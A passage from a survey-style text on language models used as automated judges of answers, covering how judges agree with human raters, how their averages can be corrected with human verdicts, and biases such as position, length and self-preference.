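The simplest automated judge is an ordinary language model given instructions. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains the original question, the two answers labelled A and B, the quality to judge, and the form the verdict should take. It can also include a rubric, a reference answer, worked examples or permission to declare a tie. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, used a very short prompt containing a passage, two summaries, and the question of which summary is more consistent with the passage.

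They took the verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words:

P(A wins) = P("Summary A") / (P("Summary A") + P("Summary B"))

If the model gives "Summary A" a probability of 0.30 and "Summary B" 0.10, A wins with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. This formula leaves out everything else the model might have written. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, but evaluators can instead sample the verdict several times and use the share of votes for A, so seven out of ten gives 0.7.

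Many evaluators instead ask the judge to reason first and then state its verdict in a fixed format that a program can find. For example, the prompt Cooper and colleagues used ends by telling the judge to think step by step and then give a number. People can check the written reasoning, but a judge can describe a flaw correctly and still choose the flawed answer, as happened in the experiments on deceptive pairs.

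A trained judge is a model that developers have trained further on examples of verdicts. *JudgeLM* (2023) used 100,000 judgements generated by GPT-4, which cost about $4,000. A judge trained this way learns to imitate GPT-4, so it can also pick up GPT-4's mistakes. Singh, Xu and colleagues explain in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026) that developers often prefer trained judges because they perform better at a smaller size and are more resistant to common biases. However, a judge trained on the answers of older models may do worse on those of newer ones. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) focuses on systems that go beyond reading the answers and build a verdict from explicit checks. For a legal memo, these might include looking up the cases it cites.

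A panel combines several judges, usually by majority vote, but the judges' shared mistakes limit how much this helps. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families on questions with answer keys. A panel that gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than one that used a majority vote.

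*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families followed human ratings more closely than one large judge did.

### The first agreement figures

The best-known figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of pairs, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Researchers have cited this result ever since as a reason to replace human judges.

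The figure leaves out ties. *MindTailor* (2026), which uses the same two measures, reports that people in that study agreed about 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them. Removing every pair that either judge calls a tie removes many of the closest pairs, which matter most when two models are similar. The answers also came from 2023 chatbots, which differed in quality much more obviously than today's leading models do.

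Liusie and colleagues tested much smaller models, with at most 13 billion parameters. One of their datasets has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, which people had rated on four qualities. When two summaries had different human ratings, the models picked the higher-rated one between about 60% and 82% of the time. The best result was for consistency (whether the summary's facts match the passage), which is the quality closest to having an answer key. The same model scored only 67% to 69% on coherence, fluency and relevance.

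Their results on podcast summaries show how much averaging helps. For a single podcast, the best judge's ranking of the summaries correlated at 0.46 with the human ranking. When they averaged over all 179 podcasts to rank the systems that wrote the summaries, the correlation was 0.97. The judge could therefore identify the better system much more reliably than the better of two summaries, at least when the systems differed enough.

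### When people disagree with each other

The claim that a judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a random person 80% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. A judge with 75% agreement would beat the human figure but still pick the less popular answer on one pair in twelve.

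A fair comparison has to score people the same way as the judge, by checking each person against the rest of the panel, as in the contracts study. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this for three software tasks in which people and models rated single pieces of work, such as code summaries. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa and allows for ratings that are close but not identical.

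In one task, people and GPT-4 rated how well programmers' messages explained the reasons for a change to a program. On the messages that people disagreed about most, alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the people's median rating, and 0.57 between one person and the median of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Alpha among the people was 0.40, but that figure compares individual ratings with each other rather than with a median.

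Selecting the contested items causes a second problem. Some items are contested because a rater was careless, so the raters look worse on them than they really are, while a judge who played no part in the selection is unaffected. On contested code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo appeared to do far better than people. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other raters' disagreements to select the contested summaries, that rater had a similar lead.

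Over all items, people scored higher than the original judges on every task, although the difference on code readability was not statistically significant. On whether a summary of Java code covered the right content, people scored 0.84 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.58. Newer models were no better overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.49 and 0.59 on the same task. All three used prompts written for older models, so a better prompt might have helped. Two methods that used a smaller model and combined the ratings of several AI agents also brought no consistent improvement.

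Using agreement with people as the standard also limits judges, because a judge that detects an error most people miss gets a lower agreement score. Training or selecting judges for agreement therefore favours the majority view, even where the minority view is defensible. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which the grading rules left a point open and three examiners disagreed about it. Of 26 automated judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. On the question about pigs, a judge with the highest possible agreement would favour whatever view most of its raters happened to hold.

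### Physicians and lawyers

In the most informative recent test on open-ended professional questions, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that other physicians had asked during their work. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The physicians compared each pair on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

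The three general models then judged the same pairs under the same conditions. They mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not about the order of the rest. Feng and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems ranked in the physicians' order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers highly. A panel of the models scored −0.067, worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

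Four systems make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs to put in order across the five qualities. If there were no ties, these numbers imply that Gemini put 22 of the 30 in the same order as people did, Claude 19, the panel 14 and GPT-5.5 12. Guessing would average 15.

Some of the judges' mistakes hardly matter. The physicians preferred Claude and Gemini almost equally often on accuracy, so swapping them was not really wrong. But GPT-5.5 came last with the physicians on all five qualities, by a clear margin on accuracy, so moving it up contradicted a firm result. The physicians also disagreed a good deal with each other. They gave the same verdict on 74% to 77% of repeated comparisons, with kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four qualities and only 0.09 on ease of verification. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, so its win calls for caution, but this is less of a concern for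 the comparison between judges and physicians.

In law, agreement depends heavily on the grading materials the automated judge is given. Nagl describes open models that graded German criminal-law exams without a sample solution or a rubric, and their grades barely correlated with human grades. In another German study, a judge with a reference solution and ten general criteria reached a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders. The tasks differed, so the reference solution may not explain the whole gap.

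An automated judge's scores can correlate well with examiners' scores and still be far too high or too low. A judge that gives every script three points too many correlates perfectly with the examiners but passes people who should fail. Nagl's most worrying example is a Polish exam for a public-procurement appeals board, in which models wrote three judgments. The official committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An automated judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90.

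Comparing answers in pairs would cancel out a judge's general leniency, but it wouldn't help if the judge couldn't detect the fundamental error, because an answer with that error could beat a plainer one without it. The automated graders in GDPval and in the study of 51 lawyers did compare answers, and they also agreed with experts less closely than a replacement should.

### 951 critiques of philosophical arguments

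The dataset by Cooper and colleagues tests judges on conceptual questions. It has 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. The positions include 68 written mainly by models, 28 from other datasets and 27 written by the researchers, in addition to those from the books, magazines and coursework mentioned earlier. Models wrote about half of the critiques.

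Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on how central a point it attacks, how successfully it attacks that point, how much of it is true, how clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, whether it sticks to one issue, and how good it is overall. A short critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people provided about a third of the 1,458 ratings. Comparing an automated judge with these ratings therefore mostly measures its agreement with one careful person.

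One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. It got between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, after several paragraphs of confident analysis.

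The models also rate one critique at a time, but Cooper and colleagues score them on pairs. For every two critiques of the same position, there is no penalty if the model's ratings put them in the same order as the human ratings. If the model reverses the order, the penalty is the difference between the two human ratings, and if it rates them equally, the penalty is half that difference. The weighted pairwise ranking error is the average penalty over the pairs for each position, averaged again over positions.

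Suppose the human ratings of three critiques are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model's are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair (human ratings) | Model's ratings | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 |

The error is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. If the human ratings of the first two critiques had been 0.52 and 0.50, the same reversal would have given an error of only 0.02 / 3. This seems sensible, since a human difference of 0.02 is mostly noise. The error also doesn't depend on how high a model's ratings are overall, because adding 0.2 to all of them leaves it unchanged.

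| Judge | Weighted pairwise ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

These results cover 856 pairs and have margins of error of about 0.02, so the order at the top is uncertain. Newer and larger models generally did better, although Cooper and colleagues had thought that training models to please users or avoid controversy might make them worse at criticising arguments.

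Random ratings have an average error equal to half the average difference between the human ratings in a pair, so that difference must be about 0.35. GPT-5's error is 23% of that difference. If GPT-5 were equally likely to misorder any pair, it would order 77% of pairs correctly. The true share is probably lower, because mistakes are more likely on pairs with close human ratings, and those mistakes add less to the error.

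All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

"Thinking", in which a model is trained to reason at length before answering, made little difference. Of ten models tested with and without it, six did slightly better with it, three slightly worse and one the same, and the largest change was 0.015. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to judging. But their prompt told every model to think step by step, so the test compared some reasoning with more reasoning and doesn't show that a judge would do as well if it answered immediately.

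People still agreed with Cooper more closely than the models did. Caspar Oesterheld also rated 209 of the critiques. On a measure that combines all the qualities, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. The results for two other raters were similar.

Human agreement also rose after discussion. Several raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained. Most of the original disagreements had come from reading a position or critique differently, or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs. So a low agreement rate between people who judged alone may reflect what they overlooked more than what they value. If so,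 an automated judge could agree with people more closely than that rate suggests.

Cooper and colleagues warn that a critique's style often indicates its quality in this dataset, which is the main reason to doubt the models' scores. Comparing only critiques from the same kind of source would be a useful check.

### A judge that accepts too much

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) uses a task closer to everyday philosophy. One model gets a definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun", and looks for a case that the definition gets wrong. Another model repairs the definition, and the cycle repeats. Everyone accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun but is still playing a game.

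Five people, the two authors and three philosophy graduate students, assessed 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5, acting as the judge, accepted 60%. Opus disagreed with individual raters 108 times, and in 96 of those cases it accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. One counterexample to the definition of a game was that children play make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people replied that make-believe without rules isn't a game, but Opus accepted the counterexample and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists.

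The usual statistics hardly reveal the problem. Opus agreed with the majority of the raters 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, while the kappas between two people ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. For a fairer comparison, we can average the results for single raters:

| | Average agreement | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 0.27 |
| Opus and one person | 64% | 0.33 |

Opus agreed with people less often than they agreed with each other, but its kappa was higher because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two people who each reject about two thirds of the counterexamples would agree 56% of the time by chance, but a person and a judge that accepts 60% would agree only 46% of the time. The correction therefore raises Opus's kappa because Opus accepts so many counterexamples. Anyone who validates a judge should also report how often it gives each verdict and in which direction it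 errs.

This leniency matters less when a judge chooses between two counterexamples, because Opus might still pick the better one. Its ratings of each counterexample's importance correlated with the human ratings at 0.59. But Drucker and Mahowald also used Opus to measure how the share of valid counterexamples changed over thousands of cycles, and they rightly treat its acceptance rates there as upper bounds.

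### Correcting the judge with a few human verdicts

Collecting more automated verdicts doesn't remove a judge's bias. If a judge favours confident answers and model A is confident, every comparison will be skewed towards A, whether or not A is better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented. To separate them, researchers need an outside assumption or some verdicts they trust.

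Human verdicts on a random sample of the pairs are enough to correct an automated judge's average. Suppose the judge compares model A's answers with an expert's on 2,000 prompts and picks A's answer 62% of the time. People then judge 200 of these pairs, chosen at random.

| | People pick A | People pick the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 92 | 28 |
| Judge picks the expert | 12 | 68 |

On these 200 pairs, people pick A 52% of the time and the judge picks A 60% of the time. The average difference between the human and automated verdicts is −8 points, which we add to the judge's overall figure:

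corrected win rate = 62% + (52% − 60%) = 54%

The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, because the same bias affects both of its averages and cancels out. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, describe several versions of this idea. In one of them, a weight controls how much the automated verdicts count:

corrected win rate = human average − w × (judge's average on the shared pairs − judge's average on all pairs)

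Setting w to 1 gives the 54% above. The value of w that gives the most precise estimate depends on how well the two sets of verdicts correlate, and is about 0.62 here.

| Estimate of A's win rate | Result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 automated verdicts | 62% | 2 points |
| 200 human verdicts | 52% | 6.9 points |
| Both, with a weight of 1 | 54% | 6.2 points |
| Both, with a weight of 0.62 | 53% | 5.7 points |

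The automated result has by far the smallest margin, but the margin only shows how precisely we know the judge's preference. The true human figure could easily lie outside it. After correction, the margin is a little better than that of the human verdicts alone, and the gain is disappointing for a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for it:

gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − π) × R²)

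Here π is the share of pairs that people judged, and R² is the squared correlation between human and automated verdicts. With π at 0.1 and R² at 0.37, the gain is about 1.5, so the 200 human verdicts are worth about 300. For them to be worth 400, R² would have to be at least 0.5. When both sides win about equally often, this requires human and automated verdicts to agree at least 85% of the time, which is higher than the agreement between two people on MT-Bench.

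*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops another method, which starts from the judge's error rates. In the example, the judge picks A on 88% of the pairs where people pick A, and on 29% of the pairs where people pick the expert. A true win rate of about 55% would produce the judge's 62%. The method is convenient if an earlier study has already measured the error rates, but it assumes that they haven't changed since.

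Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied such corrections for questions with correct answers. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A hundred human labels plus any number of automated verdicts can therefore be at most as informative as two hundred human labels.

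For example, suppose a model and a judge each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the judge passes the model's answer whenever it matches its own. In the best case, the judge's ten mistakes all fall on questions that the model got right. The judge then rejects 20 answers, half of which are right. R² is only 0.44, so each trusted label is worth at most 1.8.

A similar calculation applies to comparisons without an answer key. If people prefer a model's answers 76% of the time, as the law professors did, adding a judge that agrees with them no more than 76% of the time can help at most as much as collecting about 1.5 times as many human verdicts.

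Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than the limit allows. Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains, of 2.7 to 11 times, on eight benchmarks with answer keys, including school mathematics. The two results are compatible, because the limit doesn't apply when the automated signals are more accurate than the model. Such accuracy is plausible for school mathematics but harder to assume for a new model's essay on animal experiments, since the judge may be no better at ethics than the model.

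The correction also depends on which pairs people judge. If they skip the longest answers, the sample can't be used to estimate the judge's errors on long answers. A correction measured for one model may also be wrong for another. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers in the medical study, so a correction estimated from comparisons between Claude and Gemini would have missed most of its error.

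## Experiments on bias in human and automated judges

A small sample of human verdicts can correct a judge's average error, but it doesn't show what caused the error. To find the cause, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as which answer comes first, and check whether the verdict changes. Some of these experiments don't need an answer key. If a judge changes its preference when the two answers swap places, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong, whichever answer is better.

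### Position

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 recent science articles from *The Guardian* at closely matched lengths. Four automated judges compared the summaries in pairs, in both orders and without ties. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and on whether the prompt put the article before or after the summaries. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1, the most extreme judge, chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, it chose whichever summary came second on 26% of pairs and whichever came first on 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article.

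Evaluators therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and assume it will be the same elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini, an older judge, mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model followed the second position on 273 pairs and the first on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lopsided there, with 794 pairs to 1. Yet on MT-Bench, *Reliability without Validity* found that Haiku 4.5 was only about 4 percentage points from an even split between the two positions.

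On the same measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points from an even split, compared with 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Models that normally reason before answering were tested with reasoning switched off, so they may do better in ordinary use. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest test–retest reliability of the judges tested (0.992), because a judge that always follows the same habit will repeat its verdicts almost perfectly. An even split can also be misleading, because a judge would score zero if it picked whichever answer came first on half the pairs and whichever came second on the other half, even though every verdict depended on the order.

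Some reversals are noise. If a judge has a real preference but acts on it only with probability p each time, its two verdicts on a pair will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this limit to test four families of open-weight models from 2024. The four judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts overall, and Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%, which noise of this kind can't explain. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability q would reverse with probability q² + (1 − q)². For Gemma 2, this gives a q of about 88%. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 reversed on fewer than half of their pairs, so their reversals could be noise, a weaker position bias or a mixture.

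There is much less evidence about people, because most studies randomise the order and don't report its effect. An older wine experiment suggests that order can affect people's choices. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) had people compare several samples of the same wine without telling them the samples were identical, and the first sample had a clear advantage. The effect may be smaller for someone comparing two legal memos, who can go back and reread the first.

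### What to do with reversed verdicts

Evaluators usually address position bias in automated judges by having them judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. They then have to decide how to count pairs where the verdict changes with the order. Suppose a judge compares A's answers with B's on 100 prompts. It picks A in both orders on 49 prompts, B in both orders on 21, and whichever answer comes first on the other 30.

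| Method | A's win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge once, with A always first | 79% | 8 points |
| Judge once, with A always second | 49% | 10 points |
| Both orders, discard the reversals | 49 / 70 = 70% | 11 points |
| Both orders, count the reversals as ties | (49 + 15) / 100 = 64% | 8 points |

Counting reversals as ties gives the average of the two single-order results. Discarding them assumes that, without position bias, the judge would have preferred A at the same rate on those 30 prompts as on the rest. If the two answers to each of the 30 prompts are about equally good, a tie is the right verdict, and discarding these prompts exaggerates A's lead. If position bias hid a real difference in quality, counting these prompts as ties leaves that difference out of the result.

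The evidence doesn't settle which is more common. Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs with reversed verdicts were very slightly more alike in wording and meaning than the others (average similarity 0.876 against 0.868). This is some evidence that they aren't a special group of near-ties, but two summaries can be alike and still differ in quality. How reversals are counted can make a large difference. When Awuni and colleagues also measured how much judges favour models from their own family, they got 6.7 percentage points when they counted reversals as ties and 21.1 when they discarded them. They warn that the second figure gives more weight to the judges with fewer reversals. It seems best to count reversals as ties in the main result and to publish the reversal rate beside it.

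Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, instead counted every reversal or tie as an error. This was reasonable for their test, where one answer in each pair was known to be correct, but it makes no sense for two equally good essays. They also found that asking the judge which answer was worse, rather than which was better, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.7% to 66.2% at no extra cost, though newer judges may not benefit.

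Another remedy is to add the order to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + βx)))

Here x is 1 when A comes first and −1 when A comes second, and β measures the advantage of coming first. In the example, A's log odds of winning are 1.32 when it comes first and −0.04 when it comes second. The midpoint is 0.64, so A's win rate without a position effect would be 65.5%, and β is 0.68. *DIAL* (2026) uses this kind of model to remove position bias from several automated judges before combining their verdicts with human ones. The model works even if each pair appears in only one order, as long as the order varies across pairs, so it suits human judges and doesn't require judging every pair twice. But the simple version assumes that coming first adds the same amount to the log odds on every pair, and it may add more when the difference between the answers is hard to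 see.

Evaluators can also try to prevent reversals by letting the judge declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues added only this option to the basic question, however, more verdicts depended on the order in six of the eight settings. Judges often declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet with the article first, its rate of choosing the first summary rose from 76% to 85%.

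A longer procedure made verdicts less dependent on order. The judge considered informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency separately, wrote an analysis of the summaries on each, and could declare a tie. Compared with judging the four qualities without the analysis or the tie option, this reduced the share of order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. However, the judge now named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and declared a tie both times on 51% to 67%. Those ties may be correct, since the summaries were similar, but nobody compared them with human verdicts. Most of the remaining order dependence was in verdicts on informativeness, 43% of which still changed with the order in the median setting, compared with 4% for fluency. Deciding which facts matter most is harder than noticing a clumsy sentence, and it is closer to what a judge has to do when comparing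 two philosophical arguments.

### Length

Before Zarei and colleagues matched the lengths, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a consistent winner, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had a program count the words in each summary and send it back for revision until it was within 10% of a target. Giving the models a target length wasn't enough, as GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts were within that range only 7% of the time. After the revisions, the longer summary won 57%.

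The 74% figure isn't a pure measure of bias, because an extra dozen words in a summary can hold another important fact. Shortening the summaries removed some of those facts along with the padding. The fall from 74% to 57% could therefore reflect less bias, a smaller difference in quality or both.

*Reliability without Validity* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' judges before length control. The paper infers that length bias is now a much smaller practical concern. This seems too optimistic, because better answers to chatbot questions are often longer, so even an unbiased judge would normally show some correlation. A value near zero could mean that judges penalise length, or that the measure missed the effect. Judges also differ. *On the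 Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of four judges but not in the fourth, Skywork. The safest course is to test the chosen judge on the actual task.

People are affected too, as Yang and colleagues found with lawyers.

The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression that predicts the verdict on each prompt:

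log odds of winning = q + b × tanh(d / SD) + h

Here q is the overall difference in quality between the two models, d is the difference in length on that prompt, and SD is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient b measures how much length matters, and h adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. To compute the length-controlled win rate, the researchers fit the regression, set d to zero on every prompt while leaving everything else unchanged, and average the predicted chances of winning.

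Suppose q is 0.1, b is 0.8 and h is zero, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponent's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log odds are 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.71, so the model has a 67% chance of winning. With the length difference d set to zero, the log odds are 0.1 and the chance is 52.5%, so most of the model's apparent lead came from length.

The adjustment made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise or verbose and compared its answers with the same model's ordinary ones. Its win rate ranged from 23% to 64% before the adjustment and from 42% to 52% after it. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98. The method needs no new verdicts. LMArena's style control makes a similar adjustment to votes on Chatbot Arena.

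### When length is part of quality

The main objection is that the regression attributes the effects of everything correlated with length to length itself. If a model writes longer replies only when there is a further objection worth answering, setting d to zero removes the credit for answering it. If a model's replies are always 300 words longer than its opponent's, the length difference never varies, so b can hardly be estimated for that model.

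The adjusted win rate is also a prediction about answers that nobody wrote. If the model had to match its opponent's length, it might cut only repetition or it might cut the main argument, depending on how well it writes.

Editing the answers can separate some of these effects. An experimenter can pad an answer with sentences that only repeat what it already says and have judges compare it with the original. A judge who usually prefers the padded version is favouring length itself, since nothing else has improved. Cutting words while keeping every point tests the same thing. Lengthening the weaker answer, as Yang and colleagues did, is a less clean test because the added words may contain useful analysis. A subject expert therefore has to check the edits, which makes these experiments more expensive than a regression. The same method works for style, as in the earlier experiments where a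 more confident rewrite of a losing answer sometimes won.

Editing the answers can't settle how much extra depth is worth the reader's time. A client who asked for one page and a client who asked for a full review could reasonably choose differently between the same two memos, so the prompt should say which is wanted. If it asks for a full review, a judge who prefers the longer memo may simply be following the instructions.

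### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that models favour their own answers. Models compared their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people, and rated their own more highly than human judges did. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own writing also tended to strengthen this preference.

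A high rate of self-votes doesn't establish favouritism, however. If a model writes the best answers, an unbiased judge should choose them, even if it wrote them itself. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) makes this criticism of ordinary win rates. One solution, used in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), is to compare each judge's judgments of its own answers with those of three other models, called "gold" judges. But the gold judges have biases too, so they may be wrong when they disagree with the judge being tested.

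Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another explanation for why judges vote for their own answer when the opponent's is better. A judge that couldn't answer a question well may not be able to judge it well either, and will sometimes vote for a bad answer whoever wrote it. Earlier studies had treated these self-votes as favouritism. To separate the two explanations, the researchers measured how often the judge voted for a different model's bad answer to the same question, against the same opponent. Only the difference between that rate and the rate of self-votes can be self-preference.

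On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and for other models' wrong answers at almost the same rate, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, and the difference was 19.3 points. Over 37,448 pairs, about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported disappeared.

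Results varied widely around that average. In some cases, the corrected self-preference was negative. GPT-4, tested on the same kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, voted for its own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' weaker summaries. Several larger Qwen models still clearly favoured themselves. For subjective tasks, the researchers had to rely on other models to judge which answer was worse, so those results are less certain than those for mathematics.

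Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, each of the four families supplied both a judge and a competitor, and no judge saw its own answers. The better way to measure this bias is to hold the competitor fixed and change the judge. Comparing how a judge treated its own family with how it treated the others mostly measured the quality of the answers. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased (16 points) and Yi looked unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

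| Competitor | Win rate with a judge from its own family | Average with the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did 3 to 8 points better with its own judge, and Yi's judge was as biased as Qwen's. Adjusting for human verdicts on some of the pairs didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may be part of the reason. To a judge, each word or part of a word was about twice as predictable in its own family's answers as in other families' answers, and adjusting for this reduced the measured association by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, since an answer might be predictable to a judge because it is the kind of answer the judge rates highly.

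Not all newer judges show self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges that gave scores and found no significant self-preference after adjusting for quality, although the judges varied considerably. But GPT-5.5 rated its own medical answers highly when physicians had ranked them last. Someone who plans to use a single judge therefore can't rely on an average over ten.

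An AI judge can also favour models trained on its answers. Developers often train smaller models on answers written by a larger one, and many then use the larger one to evaluate the result. *Preference Leakage* (2026) trained models on answers from different larger models, then had the larger models judge them. The judges tended to favour the models trained on their own answers. This bias is harder to detect than self-preference because the trained model has a different name and its developer may not disclose where the training data came from.

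The usual correction is to exclude any judge related to a competitor. This is straightforward in human studies, but with automated judges it may mean giving up the best one available. An alternative is a panel with one judge from every competing family, but this puts a competitor with no relative on the panel at a disadvantage. The choice matters for close rankings. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel and one that had a judge from just one competitor's family.

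### Confidence, authority and flattery

The main experiments on how confidence and flattery affect people date from 2023 and 2024. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers in a more or less assertive tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers compared their marks with those of more careful expert annotators. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive, so asking people to list errors instead of choosing a winner doesn't remove the effect of tone.

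Signs of authority can have a similar effect. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues added fake references to some answers and attractive formatting to others. Such changes swayed both people and models, to varying degrees. A reference is a good reason to prefer an answer if it exists and supports the claim, so the remedy is to check it, though checking twenty citations in a legal memo could take longer than the rest of the judging.

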